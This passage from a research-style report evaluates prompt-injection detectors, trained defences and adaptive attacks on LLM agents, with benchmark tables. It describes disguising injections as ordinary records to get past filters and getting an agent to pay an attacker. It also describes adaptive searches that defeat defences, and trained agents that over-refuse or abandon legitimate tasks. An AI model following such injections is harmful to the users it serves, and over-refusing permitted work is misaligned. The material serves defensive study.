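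Shire and Kim's detectors were in between. They ranked ordinary prompts almost perfectly, but the DeBERTa model gave about a third of the difficult harmless prompts a score of at least 0.9, as high as many attacks. Recalibrating its scores roughly halved the calibration error but changed no decisions at the threshold of 0.5. Shire and Kim then tried every threshold for all three detectors they had trained. No threshold cut the false-positive rate on security-related prompts from public collections to 10% while keeping F1, a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms, at 0.95 or higher on ordinary prompts.

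### When attacks are rare

Even a detector that kept its test performance in use would raise mostly false alarms if attacks were rare enough. Precision is the share of alarms that are real:

precision = prevalence × detection rate / (prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

As an illustration, suppose one tool output in 10,000 is malicious, and the detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. In a million outputs, it would catch 95 of the 100 malicious ones and wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, would be 95 / 10,094, or 0.94%. In a test set where half the texts were attacks, the same detector would have a precision of 99%.

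Shire and Kim made the same calculation with the error rates they had measured. They found that 89.3% of the DeBERTa detector's alarms would be real if one prompt in ten was an attack, but only 7.0% would be if one in 1,000 was. In the illustrative case, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 10,500 for even half the alarms to be real.

The same detector has a 6.8% chance (1 − 0.99^7) of raising at least one false alarm over a task with seven harmless outputs, if its errors are independent. In practice, errors probably cluster, since an agent that reads one legal document is likely to read others. If they clustered completely, only 1% of tasks would have a false alarm. Biswas measured a much higher false-positive rate, 39.7%, for ProtectAI's detector on documents. At that rate, 97% of seven-output tasks would have at least one false alarm if errors were independent. This is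 consistent with the ProtectAI detector's results on AgentDyn, where agents using it completed almost no tasks.

A detector with low precision can still be useful, depending on what happens after an alarm. In the illustrative case, employees who review every alarm will examine about 106 outputs for each real attack. If the software instead only hides one sentence and the agent can usually continue its task, an operator might accept a hundred false alarms to prevent one theft.

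A second detector could also check only the outputs that the first one flagged. In the illustrative case, attacks make up 0.94% of those outputs, compared with 0.01% of all outputs. If the second detector had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first one's, about 47% of the outputs flagged by both would be real attacks, and the pair would catch about 90% of attacks. The errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because all three of Biswas's detectors missed most of the answer-changing injections. A second detector might therefore often repeat the first one's mistakes.

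### How common injections are in real content

The few public measurements of prevalence come mostly from web scans. Khodayari and colleagues found injections in about eight pages per million, roughly a twelfth of the rate in the illustrative case. At that prevalence, the same detector would raise about 1,300 alarms for each real injection.

Google published its own study in April 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the study used Common Crawl, a public web archive that adds 2 to 3 billion pages a month. SecurityWeek reports that Google searched for known injection patterns, then used its Gemini language model and human reviewers to remove false positives.

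Google reports that its early searches for injections returned many false positives, including research papers, educational blog posts and security articles that quoted injections to discuss them. Detectors make the same mistake with harmless prompts about security. On 2 billion pages, a false-positive rate of 1% would produce about 20 million wrong matches, so most matches in an unreviewed count would be errors.

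Most of the remaining injections seemed to be pranks or experiments by individual site owners. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's researchers as saying they found little sign of the advanced techniques in recent research. They also report that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This figure doesn't measure how common malicious injections are, since it would be the same for a rise from 100 pages to 132 as for one from 100,000 to 132,000.

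Like Khodayari and colleagues' phrase search, Google's scan misses injections with unfamiliar wording and those in targeted emails. It also leaves out company files and most pages behind a login. Google left social media for a separate study, although people have seen injections there.

Web scans also count each page once, however many agents visit it. One injection in the reviews of a popular product could reach more agents than thousands of injections on abandoned sites. An operator needs to know what share of the outputs its own agents read is malicious, which no web scan can provide.

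Measuring that share directly takes a large sample. If one output in 10,000 is malicious, a random sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing no malicious outputs. An operator would need to find none in a random sample of about 30,000 to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below one in 10,000. That conclusion holds only if reviewers recognise every injection in the sample and attackers do not change their behaviour afterwards.

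## Resistance in the model itself

An agent's attack success rate depends on both its model and any defence around it. For example, Claude-Haiku-4.5 followed the generic injection only 0.3% of the time in undefended tests by Ma and colleagues, so almost any defence tested on it would appear highly effective.

To measure what a defence contributes, a tester has to run the same agent with and without it and subtract one attack success rate from the other. In Li and colleagues' tests on AgentDyn, for example, Progent lowered the attack success rate by 36 percentage points with GPT-4o, to 1.7%, but by less than one point with Claude-Sonnet-4.5, even though the resulting rate was lower, at 0.2%. Progent also reduced benign utility by 47 points with GPT-4o and 55 points with Claude-Sonnet-4.5.

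### Undefended models and prompting defences

The table shows AgentDyn results for eleven models with no defence and with each of the two prompting defences. Each cell gives benign utility, then the attack success rate for the generic injection, both as percentages.

| Model | No defence | Prompt sandwiching | Spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.7 / 50.0 | 43.3 / 33.8 | 38.3 / 47.3 |
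| GPT-4o | 53.3 / 37.8 | 63.3 / 31.2 | 55.0 / 27.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.0 / 37.6 | 16.7 / 18.2 | 13.3 / 17.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 23.3 / 22.7 | 16.7 / 25.7 | 20.0 / 27.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7 / 20.6 | 51.7 / 23.9 | 58.3 / 16.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0 / 11.9 | 5.0 / 10.0 | 10.0 / 14.9 |
| Claude-Sonnet-3.5 | 60.0 / 11.9 | 56.7 / 11.3 | 58.3 / 3.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 71.7 / 11.7 | 56.7 / 5.4 | 36.7 / 5.7 |
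| GPT-5.1 | 61.7 / 5.0 | 58.3 / 1.2 | 56.7 / 3.4 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 71.7 / 0.9 | 70.0 / 0.4 | 68.3 / 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.0 / 0.4 | 73.3 / 0.4 | 68.3 / 0.6 |

The choice of model mattered much more than the prompt. With no defence, GPT-5-mini completed more tasks than GPT-4o did with any of the defences in the study. Only one of those defences, CaMeL, made attacks succeed less often against GPT-4o than against undefended GPT-5-mini, and GPT-4o completed no tasks under it.

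The better prompting defence also depended on the model. Sandwiching helped GPT-4o-mini far more than spotlighting did, while the reverse was true for Claude-Sonnet-3.5. With Qwen3-235B, attacks succeeded slightly more often under either defence than with neither. Li and colleagues say that both defences maintain high utility. This is true of most models in the table, but Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about half of its utility under either defence, and Kimi-K2.5 lost a similar share under spotlighting.

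### Have newer models learned the test?

Li and colleagues suspect that newer models, including the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families, learned the generic injection in training, so they based their main analysis on slightly older models. They also tested three of the newer models with other injections, including what they call adaptive ones, which they designed by hand around AgentDyn's scenarios. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

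| Model | Generic injection | Two other stock injections | Hand-designed injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.0 and 0.4 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.0 | 0.5 and 1.7 | 5.6 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 3.0 |

If these models had only memorised the generic template, injections with different wording should have worked much better. The hand-designed ones did work better, but none of the three models followed them in more than 6% of cases. GPT-5.1 was also more vulnerable to the generic injection than to the other stock ones, which would be surprising if its developer had trained it mainly against that template. Some of the resistance therefore seems to be real. It may not hold against a persistent attacker, and Li and colleagues describe their attacks as relatively weak against the latest models.

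### Models too weak to carry out an attack

A model can also have a low attack success rate because it is bad at using tools, as Command R+ did on AgentDojo. Llama 3.3 70B completed none of AgentDyn's shopping tasks, and only 2.2% of attacks in that environment succeeded. It completed a fifth of the tasks in the daily-life environment, where 28.5% of attacks succeeded.

A tester could check whether a low attack success rate reflects the model's inability to complete the tasks by giving it each attacker goal as an ordinary user request. If the model completed 30% of the goals when asked directly and 12% when they arrived in an injection, it would be obeying the injection in roughly 40% of the cases where it was able to. The 12% rate would then make the model look much more resistant than it is.

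An average attack success rate can hide where a weak model is vulnerable. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on a version of AgentDojo with 949 attacked cases. The overall attack success rate was 7.6%, but it was 27.1% in Banking and 0.4% in Workspace, which accounts for well over half of the cases. Leaving out Workspace raises the average to 18%. The model completed a quarter of the user tasks in each environment, so it was not simply worse at using Workspace's tools. The attacker's goals in Workspace may have been harder to carry out, or the injection less convincing.

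### How training for resistance works

Developers train models to resist injections in several ways, all of which start from examples with an injection in the data, such as the December bill with the attacker's extra line. StruQ separates the request from the data and also uses supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a correct answer. In this example, the correct answer is the response the model should give to the bill without the attacker's line.

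SecAlign uses pairs of answers to the same input x. The preferred answer, y⁺, pays the bill, and the rejected answer, y⁻, sends money to the attacker. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model in training gives answer y, and π₀(y|x) the probability before training. The standard loss for this method, direct preference optimisation, is:

L = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

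The function σ converts the difference in brackets to a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the training responds to that difference. The loss falls when training makes y⁺ more likely relative to y⁻. Because the loss depends only on this difference, the model can reduce the loss just by becoming less likely to follow instructions in the data.

Meta SecAlign extends this method and adds a separate role for untrusted text to the model's chat template. According to Wang and colleagues, StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign are all trained mainly on Cleaned Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers, with artificial injections added. These examples do not include tool use over many steps, or tool outputs containing instructions that the user would want the model to follow.

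Reinforcement learning lets the agent attempt whole tasks and rewards it for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single reward for the whole run does not identify which step was wrong. An agent can then learn to give up whenever data looks suspicious, because giving up reliably prevents the attack.

### Meta SecAlign on AgentDyn

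Against the same generic injection, Meta SecAlign 70B had an attack success rate of 1.9% on AgentDojo and 9.0% on AgentDyn. Li and colleagues conclude that AgentDyn's attacks are harder for such models to resist. But GPT-4o's attack success rate was 47.7% on AgentDojo and only 37.8% on AgentDyn, so the attacks are not harder for every model. Meta SecAlign's higher rate on AgentDyn therefore probably reflects a limit of its training, which worked less well on longer tasks with helpful instructions.

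Meta SecAlign still had one of the best combinations of results in the study, with 55.0% benign utility and 53.4% utility under attack. Li and colleagues therefore suggest that training may be more practical than the other defences. Comparing Meta SecAlign with its base model, Llama 3.3 70B, should show how much the training contributed. Each cell gives benign utility, then attack success rate, in per cent.

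| Environment | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 0.0 / 2.2 | 40.0 / 10.0 |
| GitHub | 10.0 / 5.0 | 55.0 / 4.4 |
| Daily life | 20.0 / 28.5 | 70.0 / 12.5 |
| Overall | 10.0 / 11.9 | 55.0 / 9.0 |

Overall, the trained model followed only slightly fewer injections than the base model, and in the shopping environment it followed more. The base model completed no shopping tasks, so it was probably failing at the attacker's tasks there too, and the increase does not mean that training made the model less resistant. The 45-point rise in utility is more surprising, because the training was supposed to improve security.

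Li and colleagues do not explain the base model's 10%. The training is unlikely to have taught Meta SecAlign to shop online or manage repositories, since the main training data contained general instructions and answers. Results for the smaller models also suggest that it did not teach such skills. In Wang and colleagues' tests on AgentDyn, Llama 3.1 8B completed 11.7% of tasks, while Meta SecAlign 8B, which was trained from it, completed 5.0%. The trained 8B model was also slightly less useful than its base on AgentDojo.

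An 8-billion-parameter model also did slightly better than a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family, which is odd, although the two groups used different set-ups, so this comparison is only suggestive. A fault in how the test software ran the 70B base model could explain all of this. The software might have misread the model's tool calls, for example, or used a chat template that suited the trained version better. Counting malformed tool calls in the logs, or running both 70B models with the same template and parser, would help show whether there was such a fault. Until then, the 45-point gain is not good evidence that training for resistance makes agents more useful, and the base model's 11.9% is a poor baseline for measuring the gain in security.

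### Training that keeps helpful instructions

In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison by testing the same base models with and without training, and training each version three times. They also found one way that training can damage an agent. In one task, the user asks for a password change, which requires a verification code that the agent can fetch with its tools. The base model fetches the code and finishes the task. The trained model stops and asks the user for the code, although its instructions are to complete the task without further help.

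Dhouib and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance in the training, which consistently discourages the model from following injected instructions in tool outputs but does much less to encourage it to follow legitimate ones. The model can therefore learn the shortcut of using tool outputs as information but never acting on their guidance. Stopping may be safer when the step involves a verification code, but a model with this habit could also stop when a file system's output includes an instruction to create a missing folder.

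RAISED tries to prevent this in two stages. A frozen copy of the model first invents small tool-using tasks, many of which require the agent to follow guidance from a tool output. It solves them and writes injections for some of the outputs. A second copy, the student, then learns to predict what the frozen copy would have written if there had been no injection. At token position i, let q_i be the frozen copy's probabilities for the next token given the clean history, and p(·|h′_i) the student's probabilities given a history h′_i, which may be clean or contain injections. Training minimises this sum, averaged over the tasks:

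L = Σ_i D_KL( q_i ‖ p(·|h′_i) )

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the frozen copy's and is zero when they are identical. If the bill contains an injection, the student is still trained to do what the original model would do with a clean bill. If a bank asks for a one-time password, the request is in both versions of the history, so the student learns to act on it as the original model did.

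For comparison, Dhouib and colleagues applied SecAlign++, the training recipe behind Meta SecAlign, to the same models. Each cell gives benign utility, utility under attack and attack success rate, as percentages.

| Model and training | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B, none | 84.5 / 64.0 / 39.5 | 61.7 / 55.5 / 53.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B, SecAlign++ | 77.3 / 74.8 / 1.1 | 45.6 / 46.2 / 1.0 |
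| Gemma-4-12B, RAISED | 83.5 / 80.5 / 1.0 | 60.0 / 55.5 / 1.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, none | 48.5 / 39.9 / 11.7 | 25.0 / 19.6 / 17.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, SecAlign++ | 50.2 / 47.7 / 4.0 | 22.2 / 20.7 / 7.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, RAISED | 50.2 / 46.4 / 0.5 | 25.0 / 25.4 / 1.9 |

Training Gemma with either SecAlign++ or RAISED cut attack success on AgentDyn from more than half of cases to less than 2%, while sandwiching and spotlighting made almost no difference, so the security gain here clearly comes from the training. However, SecAlign++ lowered Gemma's benign utility on AgentDyn by 16 points, compared with less than two for RAISED.

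A developer who tested usefulness only on other benchmarks could miss this loss. On five benchmarks of tool use without attacks, Gemma with SecAlign++ scored about the same as the original model on four and 10 points higher on the fifth. The damage appeared mainly on AgentDyn, where agents have to follow instructions from tools.

RAISED's results come from its own developers, who tested it only against static attacks. Its training tasks also resemble AgentDyn's: in both, tool outputs reveal a required next step or a way to recover from an error. It is sensible to teach agents to use such outputs, but the resemblance gives RAISED an advantage over SecAlign++ on AgentDyn that might be smaller on other benchmarks.

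### Learning from failed attempts

Wang and colleagues' method, Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning, teaches the model to reason about injections. They take correct runs of tool-using tasks, insert injections, and sample the model's next actions, some of which follow the injected instructions. A stronger model then writes a short explanation of the user's goal, the injection, and why the correct action is better than the sampled ones. Fine-tuning trains the original model to write such an explanation before it acts. Four of Wang's co-authors also worked on AgentDyn.

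On AgentDyn, training Llama 3.1 8B with the new method reduced attack success from 9.8% to 2.0% and tasks completed from seven to six out of 60. Meta SecAlign 8B did worse on both measures, completing three tasks and following 5.5% of injections. However, an agent that fails nine tasks in ten is too weak to show much about whether a defence is deployable.

On AgentDojo, training with this method reduced the attack success rate against Qwen3-8B from 17.0% to 1.1%. When Wang and colleagues switched off the trained model's reasoning, the rate rose to 14.3%. An operator who turned off reasoning to make the agent faster would therefore lose most of the protection, even though the model's weights were the same.

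Wang and colleagues also trained a version of the model on explanations that described the goal and the injection but left out the comparison with the model's own mistakes. Under an attack that learned from its successes, that version obeyed 65.0% of injections, compared with 17.0% for the full method. Being able to identify an injection seems to have given the model little protection by itself.

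### More attacks can give a weaker defence

Training a model against a few attack templates may leave it open to others, so developers also use automated tools to find attacks that succeed and then train the model on them. He et al. tested whether a tool that finds more attacks produces a stronger model, using PISmith and RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model.

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) compares two attack methods, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. Zorz and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each set of attacks, then tested both copies against three new kinds of attack. Under the strongest one, the copy trained on PISmith's larger set obeyed the attacker in 19 of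 40 cases, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy.

These cases were deliberately chosen to be hard. Simple attacks had already succeeded in them against the untrained model, so the percentages do not estimate how often attacks would succeed in general. A gap of eight cases could also be partly due to chance, although Zorz reports the same pattern in three of the four set-ups the researchers ran.

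He and colleagues attribute the result partly to repetition. Once an attack tool finds a way to override the user's request, it earns the same reward each time it rewords that attack. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in the text, which a tool can produce by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant sentences. A model trained on thousands of such variations may learn to resist little beyond that one attack.

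PIPETTE, a system from He and colleagues, gives the attack tool extra reward for succeeding with a new technique. It then trains the agent with feedback on individual tokens, so the agent can learn to ignore the injection without learning to abandon the task. Zorz reports that stock injections succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models trained this way. Attackers who revised their injections over about 250 tries broke up to 10% of the 40 hard cases. Qwen3-4B's benign utility was 65.0%, up from 61.9% before training. The tests of PIPETTE used AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, neither of which contains many helpful instructions, so the results do not rule out the over-defence that SecAlign++ showed on AgentDyn.

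The number of attempts matters for any published injection result, including developers' results for their own models. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker with 250 attempts would succeed at least once 71% of the time (1 − 0.995^250). When a developer tests a model with a filter or other safeguard running, the result describes the whole product, and an operator who gets the same model without the safeguard cannot expect the same protection.

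### Replacing the model

Operators often replace an agent's model and keep the defence around it. On AgentDyn, GPT-4o completed 30.0% of tasks under DRIFT, and 0.8% of attacks succeeded. GPT-5.1 is more capable than GPT-4o without a defence, but it completed only one of 60 tasks under DRIFT. An operator who upgraded without retesting would have had an agent that completed almost no tasks. The upgrade would also have removed most of the need for the defence, since only 5.0% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.1 alone.

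Li and colleagues do not explain why DRIFT worked so badly with GPT-5.1. DRIFT relies on a model to write plans and approve changes to them, so switching models can alter the defence as well as the agent. A separate classifier such as PIGuard is less affected because it rejects much the same text whichever model the agent uses. With PIGuard, benign utility was 10.0% for GPT-4o and 11.7% for GPT-5.1.

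Trained resistance is part of a model's weights, so an operator who replaces the model loses it. The new model's developer has to train that resistance again, and the same recipe can have different effects on different models. After SecAlign++ training, attacks on AgentDyn succeeded 1.0% of the time against Gemma and 7.8% against Nemotron, although Gemma had been much more vulnerable before training. Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning raised Llama 3.1 8B's benign utility on AgentDojo by nine points but lowered Qwen3-8B's by nine.

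An operator also cannot reproduce a trained model's protection just by copying its prompt. Wang and colleagues' Qwen models run with an added instruction to look for injections before acting. Adding the same instruction to Qwen3-8B without the defence training reduced attack success on AgentDojo only from 17.0% to 14.8%, and in the Banking suite the rate rose from 31.3% to 36.8%.

After changing models, an operator needs to test the new one both with and without the old defence. Dropping the defence may be the best choice if a successful attack could do little harm. GPT-5.1 without a defence completed twice as many AgentDyn tasks as GPT-4o with DRIFT, but attacks on it succeeded about six times as often.

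## Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most of the attack success rates reported so far were measured with AgentDojo's generic injection. Blocking that injection shows only that a defence resists its particular wording, and an attacker whose text fails can reword it.

The December bill shows how much wording can matter. When PIGuard screened the bill, it removed most of the generic injection and the attack failed. In *AutoDojo*, Ma and colleagues had a language model rewrite the injection to pursue the same goal. The new version looked like part of the bill and presented the attacker's account as the payee's new one. None of its sentences read like a command to an AI system, so PIGuard passed the whole bill to the agent. The agent paid the attacker and told the user the bill was settled.

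A static test measures how often one fixed injection succeeds against a particular defended agent. An attacker with enough time and information can find the injection that succeeds most often, and its success rate is at least as high as the measured one and may be far higher. Testing with adaptive attacks raises the lower bound on this maximum rate, but it still covers only some of the texts an attacker could write. A low score can therefore mean that the defence is strong or that the tester did not search very hard.

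Researchers who worked on image classifiers met this problem earlier. Small changes to an image's pixels can make a classifier mislabel it, and many defences against such changes did well against fixed attacks. As Ma and colleagues recount, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that many of these defences failed once attacks were adapted to them. In 2020, Tramèr and three colleagues broke thirteen more defences, whose developers had already run their own adaptive tests. A developer's statement that a defence survived adaptive attacks is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the attacker.

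### What the attacker knows, observes and can afford

The studies in this section use very different threat models, or assumptions about the attacker. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences using automated methods and human testers. Hofer and colleagues ran automated attacks on agents that had no defence. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition to attack 13 models.

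| Attacker | Knows | Observes | Can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search (Nasr and colleagues) | The attacker's goal and, in one test, the defence's full design | The agent's output and any detector's scores | 800 queries per case |
| Human testers (Nasr and colleagues) | The user's task and the attacker's goal, but not the defence | The agent's reasoning and tool calls | Repeated tries by over 500 people, for $20,000 in prizes |
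| AutoDojo (Ma and colleagues) | The content around the injection and the general families of defence | How many times each injection succeeded | Six revisions per target |
| Automated search (Hofer and colleagues) | The agent's tools and prompt format and, in one version, the user's exact request | The agent's reply and tool calls | Four separate searches |
| Human testers (Dziemian and colleagues) | The conversation so far and the exact action to cause | The agent's response | About 272,000 tries by 464 people, for $40,000 in prizes |

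Some attacks also need the model's weights, which an attacker can download for an open-weight model but not for GPT-5.

Nasr and colleagues argue for assuming a strong attacker. Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows how a system works, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails when the secret gets out. Nasr and colleagues also say that a defence offers little security if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. Ma and colleagues instead model a weaker attacker, who can post a review or send an email and can pay for a language model. Testing against the strong attacker shows whether a defence can be broken at all, while testing against the weaker one gives a better idea of what an ordinary criminal could do.

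### Twelve defences under stronger attack

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, tested twelve defences, including prompting defences, trained models, detectors and two methods that rely on information hidden from the attacker. Two of the twelve, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are defences against jailbreaks rather than prompt injection. StruQ and DataSentinel are defences against prompt injection, but the researchers tested them on single prompts, not on agents. They tested the other eight on 80 cases from AgentDojo's Slack, Travel and Workspace suites.

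For those eight, they used a search that starts with a pool of injections. A language model rewrites a few of them based on how earlier attempts went. The software runs the new versions against the defended agent, a second model rates each from 1 to 10, and the most promising go back into the pool. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the generic injection succeeded, followed by the percentage in which the search found a successful injection.

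| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 → 100 | 0 → 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 → 99 | 0 → 47 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21 → 95 | 0 → 69 |
| ProtectAI | 15 → 90 | 0 → 81 |
| PromptGuard | 26 → 94 | 0 → 75 |
| PIGuard | 0 → 71 | 0 → 49 |
| Model Armor (Google's commercial filter) | 28 → 90 | 0 → 56 |
| MELON | 0 → 89 | 0 → 71 |

The eighth defence, Meta SecAlign, is itself a model, trained from Llama 3.3 70B. The generic injection succeeded against it in 5% of cases and the search in 96%, compared with 100% for the search against the base model. The training raised the median number of queries before a first success from 14 to 37, but an automated attacker can make 37 queries very quickly.

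In the GPT-5 Mini column, the generic injection never succeeded, with or without a defence, so all eight rows would look perfect on a static benchmark. But the search succeeded in three-quarters of cases against the undefended model.

The paper reports that static attacks had success rates "as low as 1%" against the two prompting defences, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The 1% comes from running spotlighting on Meta SecAlign, which already resisted the generic injection without it. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting lowered the static attack's success rate only from 30% to 28%, so it provided hardly any protection for an adaptive attacker to overcome.

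Some defences made the search less successful. PIGuard cut its success by 29 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 26 points with GPT-5 Mini, although it also reduced Gemini's benign utility from 74% to 39%. Spotlighting cut the search's success against GPT-5 Mini by 28 points without reducing utility. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness, which fits the Gemini results better than spotlighting's result with GPT-5 Mini. But they ran each search only once and say that results vary a lot between runs, so spotlighting's advantage may not appear in a repeat run.

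Attacks on the defence MELON succeeded more often when the attacker had details of how it worked. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the tool outputs. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from an injection, so MELON blocks it. With no information about this check, the search succeeded in 76% of cases with Llama 3.3 70B. When the researchers gave it MELON's paper and code, it soon found injections that took effect only in the original run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

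For the other four defences, the researchers mainly trained an attacking model with reinforcement learning. It read a description of each defence's method, wrote an injection or jailbreak, received the response and tried again. It had 32 sessions of five rounds for each example. The attacking model succeeded in every test of StruQ and Circuit Breakers and in 98% of tests of RPO. Against DataSentinel, it made the target model do the attacker's task about as accurately as it would have with no defence.

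Human testers did even better than the search. Participants in the competition beat all 40 challenges, each of which paired one user task with one attacker goal. On 29 combinations of model and defence that both the participants and the search had attacked, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded on 69%. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. People's advantage therefore came largely from their number and variety.

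This 100% is the share of challenges that at least one participant beat, not the share of attempts that worked. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 0.4% of submissions succeeded with MELON and 11.1% without MELON. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard and 9.3% without it. A filter is unlikely to have made the agent easier to attack. The rate was probably higher because different people took part or because participants reused injections that they had already found to work. The success rate per submission in an open competition is therefore a poor measure of how much a defence helps.

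Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL, Tool Filter and similar defences out of their tests. These defences fix the agent's actions before it reads any outside data, so no wording of the attack could have succeeded in most of the chosen cases. The results are strong evidence against relying on prompts, training or detectors alone, but they do not show that adaptive attackers can defeat system-level defences like these.

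### An attacker who sees only successes

AutoDojo gives its attacker much less to work with. A thief who plants a false account number can count the payments that arrive but cannot see the failures or the agent's reasoning. Several users may also have an agent read the same planted text for different purposes. If C is the set of user requests that lead an agent to that text, the score of injection x is the number of requests for which it works:

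S(x) = Σ 1[the agent carries out the attacker's goal], summed over the requests in C

The search starts with injections from three existing attacks and ranks them by this score. In each round, a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads the five best attempts and suggests possible reasons why they scored well or badly and what kind of defence might be in place. It then writes one new injection, usually by changing or combining earlier ones. The benchmark runs it against the defended agent and adds the score to the ranking. If the attempts stop improving, the model has to change its approach. After six rounds, AutoDojo reports the best of the new injections.

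The table shows attack success rates with GPT-4o-mini, first for the generic injection and then for AutoDojo's. The AgentDojo column covers the 389 cases in Banking, Slack and Travel.

| Defence | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 → 52.4 | 51.1 → 59.1 |
| Reminder in each tool output | 39.3 → 40.4 | 37.5 → 51.1 |
| Spotlighting | 51.7 → 46.8 | 48.2 → 55.7 |
| PromptGuard | 54.2 → 49.4 | 45.9 → 53.8 |
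| PIGuard | 0.0 → 28.0 | 6.6 → 14.8 |
| ProtectAI | 7.2 → 15.4 | 8.2 → 19.1 |
| DataFilter | 12.6 → 33.4 | 21.4 → 36.6 |
| Progent | 8.2 → 7.7 | 15.2 → 12.7 |
| DRIFT | 2.6 → 6.4 | 3.6 → 7.7 |
| CaMeL | 0.0 → 0.0 | Not tested |
| ROPE | 6.4 → 4.4 | 2.1 → 2.9 |

Some rates fall because AutoDojo may not reuse the injections it starts with. A real attacker could keep whichever text worked best, so the higher figure in each cell is the better guide.

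PIGuard's 28.0% is an average over uneven results. The adaptive attack succeeded in 56.3% of Banking cases, 15.2% of Slack cases and 8.6% of Travel cases. The filter gave little protection in Banking, where the rate without a defence was 67.4%. Many Banking requests require the agent to look up details in a file or a transaction, which makes it easy to disguise an injection as an ordinary record.

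Adaptive attacks succeeded against DRIFT more than twice as often as static ones, but their success rate was still low. Ma and colleagues link the increase to the language model that DRIFT uses to evaluate instructions at runtime, since an attacker can try to manipulate that model too. The adaptive success rates for DRIFT and Progent may be too low, because the attacks were developed against versions of these defences with a cheaper auxiliary model than the one in the final test.

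CaMeL and ROPE check where a value came from, so rewording an injection should not help if their policies are correct. ROPE stopped every attack in Banking with GPT-4o-mini, and all its failures were in Slack and Travel. Its rules there probably did not cover some arguments that the attacks used. An attacker adapting to ROPE would do better to look for such gaps than to keep rewording the injection. The attacker could also choose a goal that the policy permits. AutoDojo fixes the goal in advance and changes only the wording, so it does not test this kind of adaptation.

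More rounds made the attack a little more successful. Against PIGuard, the success rate rose from 26.0% after two rounds to 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. More information sometimes made the attack less successful. When Ma and colleagues gave the attacking model PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure, the success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The model produced text aimed mainly at getting past the filter, and the agent was less likely to follow it. Giving an attacker more access therefore does not guarantee a stronger test. Although a perfect attacker could ignore unhelpful information, an actual search may not.

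The results also depend on the agent's model. Without a defence, AutoDojo succeeded in 1.8% of cases against Claude-Haiku-4.5 and 8.7% against GPT-5.4-mini. With PIGuard, the rates were 0.8% and 5.1%. Against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with PIGuard, the success rate rose from 0.0% to 8.2%. Six rounds raised the attack's success rate far less against these models than against GPT-4o-mini.

Training PIGuard on AutoDojo's injections would probably stop many of them, but the attacker could then run the same search against the retrained version. Ma and colleagues doubt that updating a filter can stop such attacks permanently, because the attacker can always adapt to the latest update.

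### Requests that leave the action open

Like PIGuard, some other defences do worse when a request lets outside content determine more of what the agent does. The table gives the success rates that Ma and colleagues reported for adaptive attacks on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, for each kind of request.

| Defence | Everything specified | Details open | Action open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3 | 60.5 | 79.2 |
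| PIGuard | 17.3 | 31.1 | 54.2 |
| ProtectAI | 3.9 | 18.5 | 45.8 |
| DataFilter | 20.5 | 38.2 | 54.2 |

When a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, the agent is already looking for instructions in the list. An attacker can add another entry in the same style, and a filter has no suspicious wording to detect. If the user asks only for an address change, an injection has to draw the agent away from its task.

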